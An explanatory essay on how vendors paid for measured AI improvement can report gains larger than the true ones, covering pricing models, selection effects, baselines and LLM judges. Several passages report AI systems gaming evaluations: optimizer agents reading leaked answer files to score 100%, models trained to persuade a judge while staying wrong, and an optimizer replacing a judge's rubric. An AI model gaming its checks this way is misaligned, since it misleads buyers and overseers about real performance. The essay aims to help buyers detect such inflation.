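# Conflicts of Interest When Evaluation Vendors Are Paid for Demonstrating Improvement

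## Who pays, who measures and who gains

Companies that use AI systems often hire other companies to test or improve those systems. An *evaluation vendor* measures how well a system performs. An *optimization vendor* tries to improve a system's performance, and often measures the result as well. A vendor that earns more when the measurement is favorable has a reason to want a good result whether or not it is accurate. Credit rating agencies, pollution auditors and energy-saving contractors have all worked under some version of this conflict of interest, which now appears in AI contracts.

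The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, a newsletter article on software pricing, describes a hypothetical online furniture retailer that uses an AI support agent (a program that answers customers and can act on their orders) to handle returns and late deliveries. In a slightly modified version with invented numbers, the agent settles 50 of every 100 conversations without human help, and the retailer hires an optimization vendor to raise that figure for $10,000 per percentage point gained. The vendor takes a copy of the retailer's old support tickets, rewrites the agent's instructions, tests the new version and reports that it settles 62 in 100. It then bills the retailer $120,000 for a gain that nobody at the retailer has checked with their own count.

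Afiniti, which runs an AI system that decides which caller goes to which human agent in a client's call centre, both measures the system's improvement and earns a commission on it. According to *How It Works*, a page on the company's website, the system runs for 20 minutes and then switches off for five, throughout the day. While it is off, the client's own routing takes over, and performance during those periods serves as the baseline. At the end of each month, Afiniti charges a commission on the difference. This design is better than comparing this year with last year, because the "on" and "off" periods share the same season, staff and promotions.

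### A conflict of interest is not an accusation

None of that is evidence that Afiniti's figures are wrong. The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where a committee of the US Institute of Medicine set it out in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as valid research. For a vendor that measures its own work, the primary interest is getting the number right and the secondary interest is the fee. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, and the conflict exists even if the fee never sways anyone, so identifying a conflict does not imply that anyone has acted improperly.

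People with a conflict of interest tend to reply that they should be judged on their record or the quality of their work. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. It also argued that most people who rely on the work cannot check it, and that those who can may do so only after the harm is done. Finally, it pointed to research suggesting that people can be influenced without noticing.

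Its remark that many decisions are close calls matters a good deal for AI. When a customer writes "ok, I'll try that" and never comes back, it is unclear whether the agent solved the problem. A person or program has to judge thousands of conversations like this one, and a slight bias in the doubtful cases can move the total by several points without any single judgment looking wrong.

### What the vendor measures

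The *baseline* is the performance level from which the parties count a gain, here the retailer's 50 in 100. The *reported gain* is the improvement the vendor measures, here 12 points. The *true gain* is how much better the retailer would do on new cases with the service than without it.

The measured gain and the true gain can differ a lot. Suppose the retailer simplified its returns policy while the vendor was at work, so the old agent would have improved to settling 53 in 100 conversations without the vendor's help. Suppose also that the new agent settles only 59 in 100 of next month's conversations, despite scoring higher on the vendor's test. The true gain is then 59 minus 53, or 6 points. The retailer has paid $20,000 per point of true gain, twice the agreed price, even if nobody lied.

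The drop from 62 to 59 is an ordinary side effect of how vendors tune agents. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* describes the process for Foundry, the company's platform for building agents. In its example, an agent that approves business trips let through a $4,800 trip without the vice president's sign-off because it never checked the department's budget. A developer adds a rule about cost thresholds that fixes this case, but emergency trips that used to go through now get stuck in review. So Microsoft automated the tuning. One model reads the failed runs and proposes new instructions. The system then scores every candidate on the same cases and with the same scoring rules as the original version, and a developer reviews the winner before it goes live.

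The winning candidate is the one that does best on those particular cases. Microsoft's engineers have seen proposed fixes pass the test and still make the agent worse on inputs the test did not contain, so they keep a human in the loop. The usual protection is a *held-out test*, made up of cases that the vendor has neither seen nor used for tuning. The retailer could keep back a thousand tickets and run the finished agent on them.

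A held-out test doesn't show what would have happened without the vendor. To find that out, the retailer needs a *randomized holdout*, a randomly chosen share of conversations that go to the old agent for comparison. Afiniti's "off" minutes provide a similar comparison, but calls are assigned by time rather than at random.

People cannot read every transcript, so companies often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the output of an AI system. An LLM judge is cheap and can run continuously, but whoever runs the measurement writes the instructions it follows.

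### Who holds which role

Every arrangement of this sort involves three jobs: doing the work, measuring it and paying for it. The risk depends mostly on which of these jobs the same party does.

| Arrangement | Does the work | Measures it | Pays | What a better number brings the measurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based pricing | Vendor | Usually the vendor, under a definition in the contract | Buyer, for each result or by level of performance | A larger fee |
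| Self-graded guarantee | Vendor | Vendor | Buyer pays up front; vendor gives money or credit back if it finds a shortfall | No refund to pay |
| Third-party audit | The company that built the system | An organization that neither built nor bought it | Often the company under audit; sometimes a buyer, a government or a charity | Nothing directly under a flat fee, but perhaps another engagement |

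*Outcome-based pricing* means charging per result achieved instead of per user, hour or unit of computing. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product*, a guide for accountants, sorts these contracts by how they link payment to results. Some charge for each success, and some sell successes in prepaid bundles. Others raise the fee in steps as the success rate rises, or combine a fixed fee with refunds and bonuses around agreed thresholds. With tiers or thresholds, a few doubtful conversations can change what the vendor is paid. If the fee jumps at a 60% success rate, how those conversations are classified matters much more to a vendor at 59.8% than to one at 57%.

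In a *self-graded guarantee*, a vendor promises a level of performance, with money at stake, and measures for itself whether it kept the promise. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced one in June 2026. *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026) explained that a Cognition program estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed for the work Devin completed. The company converts those hours into a dollar value and compares it with what the customer has spent. If the value falls short, Cognition issues credits of up to $10 million.

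In a *third-party audit*, someone other than the vendor does the measuring, but this does not determine who pays. Under the *client-pays model*, called issuer-pays in credit rating, the organization being assessed chooses and pays the assessor.

### Fees that depend on the finding

The retailer's contract pays the vendor $10,000 for each additional point the vendor reports. Accountants and lawyers call this a *contingent fee*, meaning a fee whose size depends on what the measurement or audit finds. Anyone who reads the contract can work out the incentive.

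A flat fee removes that clause but leaves a weaker incentive to report favorably. Imagine an auditor who charges the same amount whatever it finds, and who expects to make $40,000 on next year's audit if the client rehires it. If it puts the chance of being rehired at 80% after a favorable report and 50% after a harsh one, the favorable report is worth an extra $12,000 to it on average (30% of $40,000). This incentive appears in no contract, and it grows with the length of the relationship and the share of the auditor's income that comes from one client. Accountants' professional rules address such incentives without using the phrase "conflict of interest". The National Academies note that the American accountants' code refers instead to threats to independence and objectivity, some of which come from financial interests.

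Repeat business can also reward accuracy. A lenient assessor loses work if the people who rely on its numbers choose the assessor and can eventually tell accurate numbers from inaccurate ones. A conflict of interest arises when the party being assessed chooses the assessor. A milder conflict arises when the buyer chooses but never sees the true gain, because the buyer must then decide whether to renew based only on the reported gain.

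Some vendors tie their employees' pay to customer renewals. In a 2026 survey of about 305 software executives, half of the companies planned to use more "forward-deployed engineers", technical staff who work alongside the customer. According to SaaStr's summary of the survey, *The Builder's Economy* (2026), these engineers' variable pay commonly depends on whether the customer renews (76%) and whether it buys more (74%). An engineer paid this way who also reports what the product achieved has a financial stake in the findings, even if the customer pays a flat subscription.

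Cognition's guarantee combines the two kinds of dependence. The contract provides for the credits, and the company makes its comparison near the end of the contract year, about when a customer decides whether to renew.

### Why buyers accept it

The main attraction of these contracts is that they move risk to the vendor. Buyers who pay per result are meant to pay only when the AI works, whereas subscribers pay either way. This can be expensive for the vendor. According to Rike and Buchanan's *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (2026), Intercom, a maker of customer service software, priced its Fin agent at $0.99 per resolved conversation when it expected each one to cost $1.21. It lost money on each resolution at first, and margins recovered only later.

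Vendors also argue that the fee motivates them to keep working. Masin, of the support automation company Gradient Labs, told Future Nexus that automating only 10% of a client's conversations feels like earning 10% of what the company could. This is a good argument, since a flat fee doesn't provide the same incentive. But the fee rewards a generous count as much as a real improvement. It shifts risk to the vendor only to the extent that the count is accurate, because the buyer also pays for every failure that the vendor records as a success.

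Futurum, a technology research firm, observes that vendors and buyers often define a successful outcome together. But BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI* cites a survey in which 47% of buyers struggled to set clear, measurable outcomes. In customer service, vendors fall back on indirect signs of success, such as a customer's silence, and TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* points out that the vendor choosing the sign also sends the invoice.

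The other, practical reason is that the vendor has the data and the skill. In one of Deloitte's worked examples, the vendor takes the customer's past tickets and policy documents and tunes the agent on its own machines, where neither the customer nor an outsider could do the same job. By the time the agent goes live, the vendor has the logs and a working test. Asking it for the number costs almost nothing, while an independent count means paying someone to rebuild all of that.

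According to *The Pricing Split* (Kirkpatrick, 2026), very large companies accept outcome-based prices for AI partly because they have data teams to define and audit the outcome, while small companies accept them because they cannot afford a fixed AI bill in a slow quarter. Small companies are therefore probably more dependent on the vendor's figures.

### How common outcome-based pricing was in 2026

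Outcome-based pricing was a minority practice, but it was growing. The investment firm ICONIQ surveyed companies in the second quarter of 2026 for its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), the survey that SaaStr summarized. Of the companies building AI products, 23% used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier, while 57% used subscriptions and 42% charged for consumption. The average company mixed 1.7 pricing models, so a firm among the 23% may well earn most of its money some other way.

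*AI Pricing*, a 2026 study by the consultancy Bain, found a lower figure. Only about 10% of the companies studied relied on outcome-based charges, while 55% charged for output and 35% for effort. The gap is probably due partly to different definitions. Bain classifies pricing by who carries the risk of poor quality, and it counts a recommended sales lead as output because the vendor is paid whether or not the lead is any good. HubSpot charges $1 for each recommended lead and calls this outcome-based pricing. Customer support was the only category in which Bain found outcome-based pricing to be well established.

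Buyers were less enthusiastic about outcome-based pricing than talk in the trade suggests. In Kirkpatrick's survey, published in August 2026, 42.3% of companies whose vendors bill AI separately preferred a price per user, and 21.1% preferred to pay for outcomes. A Piper Sandler survey cited by Activant Capital put the preference for outcomes at 7%. Both surveys measured buyers' preferences rather than the number of contracts using each model.

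Large sellers were starting to tie payment to results anyway. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun offering some major customers this arrangement for tasks such as support conversations. The same month, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told investors that customers could sign custom contracts priced on the extra revenue its agents bring in or the money they save, according to Dong's Chinese news article *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*. Pricing on added revenue or savings requires a baseline, unlike pricing on a simple count of resolved conversations, and the surveys do not separate the two.

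## How a reported gain can exceed the true one

A contract that pays for added revenue or savings pays for the difference between two measurements. Someone has to decide which cases go into each measurement, what counts as a success and when to stop counting. Honest people make all of these decisions for good reasons, but any one of them can push the reported gain above the true gain.

### Picking the best of many attempts

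Suppose a system sorts the retailer's incoming tickets correctly 70% of the time. A vendor, again paid $10,000 per point, writes 20 new versions of the system's instructions and tests each on 200 tickets. All 20 are exactly as good as the original, but nobody knows that yet.

A version will rarely score exactly 70%, because 200 tickets are only a sample. The typical gap between a score and 70% is the *standard error*, here √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.0324, or 3.24 percentage points. About two-thirds of the versions will score between 67% and 73%. The vendor reports the highest of the 20 scores, which will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 6 points, above the true rate if the scores are independent. The retailer therefore pays about $60,000 for a reported 76%, although the system still sorts 70% of tickets correctly.

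The false gain grows slowly as the vendor tries more versions. The best of four would score 3.3 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 8.1. A bigger test reduces the false gain. With 2,000 tickets, the standard error falls to 1.02 points, and the best of 20 scores only about 1.9 points too high on average. If the vendor scores the winner again on a held-out test, the false gain averages zero, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over to new tickets. Any single retest on 200 tickets can still be off by several points in either direction.

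The 6-point figure assumes independent scores, but a vendor usually runs all its versions on the same tickets, so their scores are correlated. An easy batch raises all 20 scores together, which gives the vendor no advantage from picking the highest. Picking the highest inflates the result only through tickets on which the versions disagree. Two independent versions that are each right 70% of the time would disagree on 42% of tickets. Rewrites of the same instructions might disagree on only 10%, in which case the best of 20 would beat the true rate by about 3 points, and the retailer would still pay $30,000 for a gain produced by chance.

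Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the problem arises wherever people choose by estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best will on average turn out worse than its estimate. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The best-looking option then appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. If those values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error.

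Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates scores when language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score better. In their preregistered main study, when the models chose between rewrites using 16 cases, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out cases by 13 to 20 points. With 256 cases, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In separate runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first improved on the version they competed against. Two existing prompt optimizers also overstated their gains when choosing with 16 cases, GEPA by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7.

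Public rankings of AI models have the same problem on a smaller scale, even when companies don't privately test several models and publish only the best. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analyzed a snapshot of 173 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. They estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the joint leaders' 79.2% score. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

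The retailer hired the vendor to keep the best version, but it is a mistake to base the bill on the same score used to pick that version. The retailer can ask how many versions the vendor tried and what each one scored. If the scores spread around the old rate about as widely as the standard error predicts, the best version's apparent gain was probably due to chance.

### Tuning on the test cases

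The vendor in that example wrote its versions without looking at the test tickets. Many developers do debug on the test cases, with no intent to mislead, as in Microsoft's travel-approval example. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that once developers reuse test items for tuning, those items become part of the search, and the winning version's score may not match its performance on fresh data. In their experiments with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, correcting for this reuse could change the conclusion about whether a tuned system beat the default.

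In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. On the 24 cases that GEPA used to choose between versions, the agent's score rose by 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 500 held-out cases about different topics, it rose by 0.079. Reporting only the result from the 24 cases would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6.

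Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two gains to selection from a small sample with a noisy judge. When they repeated the tuning with different random seeds, the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, which also points to luck. Nearly half of the winning instructions consisted of memorized answers to training questions, but these hardly helped, since the score rose by only 0.090 even on the training questions themselves. So a vendor's prompt can contain something embarrassing that doesn't explain the inflated number.

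Leaked answers can greatly inflate scores. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reported on months of running automated prompt optimization, mostly for contract and compliance review. In early runs, agents found saved copies of the expected answers and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%. Wahi's team noticed the leak because the agents had passed a case with a faulty expected answer that no honest analysis could produce. The team now plants impossible cases and investigates any perfect score.

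A held-out test would expose both kinds of tuning, provided its cases aren't near copies of those the vendor had. Lumer and colleagues kept whole topics apart for this reason. The retailer could hold back some product lines or a later month's tickets, as well as a random thousand.

### Starting from an unusually bad period

A held-out test doesn't help if the baseline was too low. Suppose the retailer's support agent settles 50 of every 100 conversations in an average month, but only 44 in March, when a carrier loses a lot of parcels. The retailer hires a vendor in April and uses March as the baseline. If the parcel trouble was entirely temporary, April would on average have returned to 50 without any help. The vendor reports a gain of 6 points and bills $60,000.

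Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. After an extreme measurement, the next one tends to be more ordinary, because part of what made the first one extreme was temporary. The size of the rebound depends on how large that temporary part was. If two-thirds of March's shortfall was temporary and the rest came from a lasting fault in the agent, the retailer should expect to regain 4 points without changing anything. Choosing a baseline because it was low can exaggerate a gain in the same way as choosing a version because it scored high, and Hu and Tang use the same term for the loss their winning rewrites suffered on new cases.

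The baseline can be a bad month even if nobody chose it for that reason, because companies look for help when things are going badly and the last full month is the natural baseline. Disease management companies, which sold programs for people with chronic illnesses, had the same problem with patients who had just had an expensive year.

The retailer can check whether the baseline month was unusually low by plotting a year or two of monthly figures from before the contract. If that month is among the lowest, an average over the whole period would be a fairer baseline, though it still wouldn't account for a real change in conditions. A comparison group would account for both problems, whether created by a randomized holdout or by switching the system on and off, as Afiniti does.

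### Choosing the metric afterwards

The retailer could judge its support agent by the share of conversations settled, the time each one takes, customer satisfaction, repeat contacts or refunds issued. Suppose the vendor's work changed none of these and they vary independently. If each metric has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the threshold for improvement by luck, the probability that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten metrics it is 40%. A vendor that chooses its headline metric after seeing the results therefore has a fair chance of reporting an improvement that did not happen.

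Tracking several metrics is normal. In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) studied 2,101 experiments on Optimizely, a platform for testing changes to websites. The average experiment tracked 4.67 goals, and one tracked 70. Most of these companies had more than one number to choose from, though this doesn't show that anyone chose which to report after seeing the results.

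Changing a metric halfway can also be justified. If the retailer discovers that conversations got shorter because customers were giving up, keeping the original metric would be foolish. The vendor should then measure the gain on the new metric with new data, since the switch was based on the old data.

To check, the retailer needs the results for every metric the vendor tracked and a dated document that names the main one. Some AI evaluators are starting to produce such documents. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the PrepEval Protocol, a checklist that stresses registering the plan before most of the testing begins.

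### Excluding hard cases

The ticket-sorting system gets 140 of 200 tickets right. If the vendor removes ten of the 60 failures as "out of scope", the score rises to 140 out of 190, or 73.7%, and the fee goes up by $37,000, even though the system hasn't changed.

Some cases do deserve removal. The same newsletter cites OpenAI's finding that many items in SWE-bench Verified have evaluation flaws. One of Wahi's test cases required the agent to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Elsewhere, a data-loading fault had labeled clauses as acceptable when the human reviewer had described them as violations. Berman and colleagues discarded most of the 9,214 experiments they started with, including trial runs in which every visitor saw the same page, and published their rules for doing so.

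The bias can arise even if every removal is justified. A vendor naturally investigates the cases it failed, so it finds and removes the faulty ones. It has no reason to look for cases it passed only because the answer key was wrong, so those stay in the test.

A list of the removed cases, with a reason for each, would let the retailer recalculate the score. Counting all ten as failures brings it back to 70%, its lower limit. The retailer can also check whether the vendor applied the same removal rule to the baseline, and whether the person who chose the cases to remove could see which ones had failed.

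In a randomized comparison, unexpected group sizes suggest that the groups may not be comparable. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, criticized an advertising study that was designed to split its audience evenly but showed one kind of advertisement 65,495 times and the other 83,331 times. They put the odds of so uneven a split arising by chance at about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰. They pointed to the advertising platform, which chooses who sees each advertisement, so the groups were no longer comparable even if the researchers removed nobody.

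### Stopping when the number looks good

Companies often compare two versions of a product with an *A/B test*, which shows each version to randomly chosen users. Suppose the retailer's vendor checks the results every morning and ends the test on the first day the new agent is clearly ahead. The measured difference rises and falls by chance, so each check is another opportunity to stop when it happens to be high. If the two versions are identical and the significance threshold is 5%, a single check gives a false positive 5% of the time, while ten evenly spaced checks give at least one about 19% of the time.

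Berman and colleagues used Optimizely experiments from 2014 to check whether people really stop tests when the results look good. The platform displayed a running "chance to beat the baseline", and users could stop whenever they liked. Nothing about a test changes when that figure passes 90%, so a sudden jump in stopping there means people are reacting to the number. In the latest version of the study, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, they found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the affected tests, this raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%.

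That increase is smaller than one might expect from the 73%, because a third of the discoveries would have been false anyway. About three-quarters of the changes that these companies tested had no effect. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, which covers 2,766 experiments, similarly found that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level were false, mainly because about 70% of the changes had no effect. When most changes don't work, even properly run tests will produce many false successes.

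Other evidence suggests that early stopping is far from universal. *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* examined 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on a large e-commerce platform and found essentially no sign of early stopping, or of people trying several analyses until one worked. It suggests that organizational learning and economic incentives may explain the difference from academic research. A shop that tests its own website has little to gain from fooling itself, since it bears the cost of a useless change. Berman and colleagues made the same point but added that an outside agency assessing its own campaigns has a strong incentive to report success, which they offered as a likely motive but did not measure. A vendor on a contingent fee is in the agency's position, so I would be wary of applying the e-commerce result to it.

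Stopping early also leaves a small sample, in which an effect looks clear only if it is exaggerated. Kohavi and colleagues give an extreme example, though they don't attribute it to early stopping. A 2023 paper reported that rounding the corners of website buttons raised the click rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with roughly 2 to 3 million users each, fixing the main metric and the duration beforehand. They found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

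A vendor may stop early because every extra day with the worse version loses the client sales. Many people also don't know that repeated checking affects the result. Some statistical methods allow for repeated checking, and Optimizely introduced one in 2015. If the vendor didn't use such a method, the retailer can compare the day the test stopped with any end date in the test plan. It can also let the test run for a few more weeks and see whether the gain shrinks.

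### Tuning to an LLM judge

When an LLM judge does the scoring, a vendor can raise the score by producing answers that suit the judge, whether or not they are better for customers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration using AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. A "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text every time had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. This was a deliberate attack on a judge that is now old, and simpler constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time.

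More recent work shows that a judge's scores can be inflated without anyone intending an attack. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them whenever a judge without an answer key approved their answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' reasoning, which left room for a large gap. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so if a system is right 90% of the time, its accuracy can be overstated by at most 10 points. When the models could reason step by step, the gap was about 9 to 13 points.

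Zhou also produced the effect without any training, by having a judge pick the best of 16 computer programs for each problem. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the programs' actual success rate in automated tests grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A vendor does much the same thing when it tries many versions and keeps the one its judge scores highest.

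Wahi saw two similar failures in commercial use, neither of which required anyone to cheat. In the first, an optimizer began wrapping each of an agent's explanations in vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. In the second, the optimizer was tuning a judge that rated code, and it replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5 every time. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original scores were, so the system selected the broken version as an improvement. Wahi's test sets had only 9 to 100 cases, so the percentages are rough.

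LLM judges have many consistent biases that an optimizer can exploit. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts them into 12 types, including a preference for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first. Choosing a stricter judge does not easily fix this. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts tuned to a strict judge tended to overfit, and they transferred less well to a lenient judge than prompts tuned to a lenient judge did to a strict one.

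An obvious check is to score the same answers with a different judge and suspect any gain that disappears. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) did this with judges from other model families, and its advantage over a rival method held up. Lumer and colleagues' gain also survived a change of judge. But a panel of other judges from three model families still accepted 55% of Zhou's wrong answers, even though all three had to agree, so a gain can survive a change of judge and still be false.

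Zhou had more success by making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one being graded. This cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to about 1%. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that either matches or doesn't, so it suits arithmetic better than responses to a complaint about a late sofa delivery.

For the retailer's conversations, the more practical test is a *back-check*, which measures a sample of cases a second time to test the first assessor's accuracy. People would read a random sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Lumer and colleagues did a small version of this when one of them labeled 48 citations. The judge that checked factual support agreed with the human 80% of the time, and it was too lenient in seven of its nine errors.

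The retailer should back-check conversations from both before and after the tuning, because the judge's error rate can change. Suppose the agent settles 50 of every 100 conversations in both periods, and the judge correctly passes all of those. Before the tuning, the judge also passes 10% of the unsettled conversations, so the score is 55. Afterwards, the agent's replies sound more conclusive and the judge passes 30% of the unsettled ones, so the score is 65. At $10,000 a point, the retailer pays $100,000 for this gain, even though the agent settles no more conversations than before.

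## Outcome-based pricing: who decides that an outcome happened

A support vendor that charges per solved problem earns nothing when its AI agent fails. Sierra, which builds customer service agents, bases much of its sales pitch on this fact. The older way to sell support software is by the seat, with an annual fee for each employee who uses it. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that a company selling both seats and an AI agent has mixed motives, because a good agent lets the client employ fewer people and so buy fewer seats.

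Suppose the furniture retailer pays $1,200 a year for each of 100 seats. If an AI agent lets it manage with 60 employees, the seller loses $48,000 a year in seat fees. Sierra suggests that buyers ask such a seller how much their seat bill will shrink. Sierra doesn't charge by the seat, so it doesn't lose this revenue when the AI works. It also says the fee gives the client a reason to send Sierra more conversations.

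Sierra is right about per-seat pricing, but while an outcome fee removes the motive to sell a weak agent, it creates a motive to count outcomes generously. Sierra agrees the criteria for each outcome with the client beforehand, and "in most cases" charges nothing if the agent fails or hands over to a person. Morgan's *Is Bret Taylor's Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?* quotes a 2025 interview in which Taylor, Sierra's founder, said more simply that a transfer to a real person is free. Morgan asks what happens when the agent completes 90% of a task before handing over, and who decides whether the result was good enough. At Sierra, that depends on the individual contract.

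Vendors have the strongest motive to count generously when margins are thin, because the billed conversations also have to cover the cost of the failed ones. If a vendor spends $0.60 on each conversation and bills half of them, its cost per billed conversation is $1.20. At a price of $0.99, it loses $0.21 on each one. If it counts 65 in 100 conversations as solved instead of 50, its cost per billed conversation falls to $0.92 and it makes a profit. Rike and Buchanan advise vendors to track this margin closely, but a vendor can improve it either by building a better agent or by loosening its definition of "solved".

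### Paying for an imperfect measure

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure some of their output. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills the test covers and drop whatever it leaves out, such as curiosity and clear writing. A footnote mentions a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

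Their central result is that the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as the other activities competing for the same person's time get harder to measure. In the extreme case, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing to the owner. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed payment and doesn't mind how to divide it between speed and care. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to put all of that work into speed, so the best bonus is zero, even if the builder doesn't mind bearing risk.

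Few real jobs are that stark, and a support vendor on a flat fee may not try very hard. Still, the retailer can measure whether a conversation ended more easily than whether the customer's problem was solved, so a vendor paid for ended conversations has a reason to work on ending them. Baker (1992) concludes in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that when a contract pays for something other than what the buyer wants, the incentives will generally fall short of the ideal, by an amount that depends on how closely the measure and the goal move together.

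The builder neglects the unmeasured work but doesn't falsify anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom deal with falsification in a footnote, where they suppose that the agent can manipulate the measure at some cost. A small model along those lines shows what a higher fee does. Let the vendor produce a real gain of *e* points, at a cost to itself of *e*²/2, and inflate the measurement by a further *g* points, at a cost of *kg*²/2. All money is in thousands of dollars. The number *k* describes how hard inflation is compared with real work. The retailer sees only the total, *e* + *g*, and pays a fee of *b* for each point of it, so the vendor's profit is:

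*b*(*e* + *g*) − *e*²/2 − *kg*²/2

The vendor adds real gain until the next bit costs as much as the fee it brings in, which happens at *e* = *b*. It likewise adds inflation until *kg* = *b*, so *g* = *b*/*k*. The real share of the reported gain is then *e*/(*e* + *g*) = *k*/(1 + *k*), which does not depend on the fee.

With *k* = 3 and a fee of $6,000 per point, the vendor delivers 6 real points and 2 false ones. The retailer pays $48,000 for a reported gain of 8 points, of which 75% is real. If the retailer doubles the fee, it gets 12 real points and 4 false ones, still 75% real. If it instead keeps the original fee and makes inflation three times as costly (*k* = 9), the false points fall from 2 to about 0.7, and 90% of the reported gain is real.

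A retailer that knew *k* could work out that a nominal $6,000 per reported point means $8,000 per real point, and decide whether that was worth paying. The vendor would still waste money on inflating the measurement. If a real point is worth $8,000 to the retailer, a fee of $6,000 per reported point leaves the two companies best off together, with a separate fixed payment to divide the proceeds. In general, the best fee is *k*/(1 + *k*) times the value of a real point, so less of the vendor's pay should depend on the measurement when it is easier to inflate.

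In practice the retailer doesn't know *k*, and the constant 75% depends on both costs rising in the same way. If the first few false points cost nothing, because some conversations are doubtful and the vendor can count them either way, a higher fee makes the real share larger. If the agent has already solved every problem it can, a higher fee only adds false points. The fee can therefore matter, but the model still suggests that a buyer worried about the count should try to make it harder to inflate before negotiating the fee.

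Some vendors avoid the problem by charging for every conversation, solved or not. Decagon, a competitor of Sierra and Intercom, offers both per-conversation and per-resolution pricing. In *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, Jiang (2024), Decagon's director of product, reported that most of its customers chose to pay per conversation. Jiang argued that under per-resolution pricing, a vendor can count a success when an upset user leaves. Customers also liked having predictable bills, so their choice doesn't show that they distrusted the count. Per-conversation pricing is also flawed, because a vendor can collect a second fee when a user whose problem persists starts another conversation.

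### What Intercom charges for

Intercom's rules for Fin are unusually easy to examine because the company publishes them in detail. As of November 2026, it charged $0.99 for most kinds of "outcome", and for at most one outcome per conversation. The most common kind is a resolution. A resolution is *confirmed* if the customer writes something like "ok thanks" after Fin's last answer, and *assumed* if the customer leaves without asking for more help. *Pricing por resultado en IA* (Velasco, 2026) gives the required period of silence as 24 hours, as did an Intercom support engineer in 2025.

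The table follows Intercom's billing page.

| What happens | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that Fin's answer helped | Yes |
| The customer leaves after an answer, satisfied or not | Yes |
| Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a handover to a person | Yes |
| An employee steps in after Fin's answer, before the customer has asked for more help | Yes |
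| The customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration and hands over | No |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom removes the charge |

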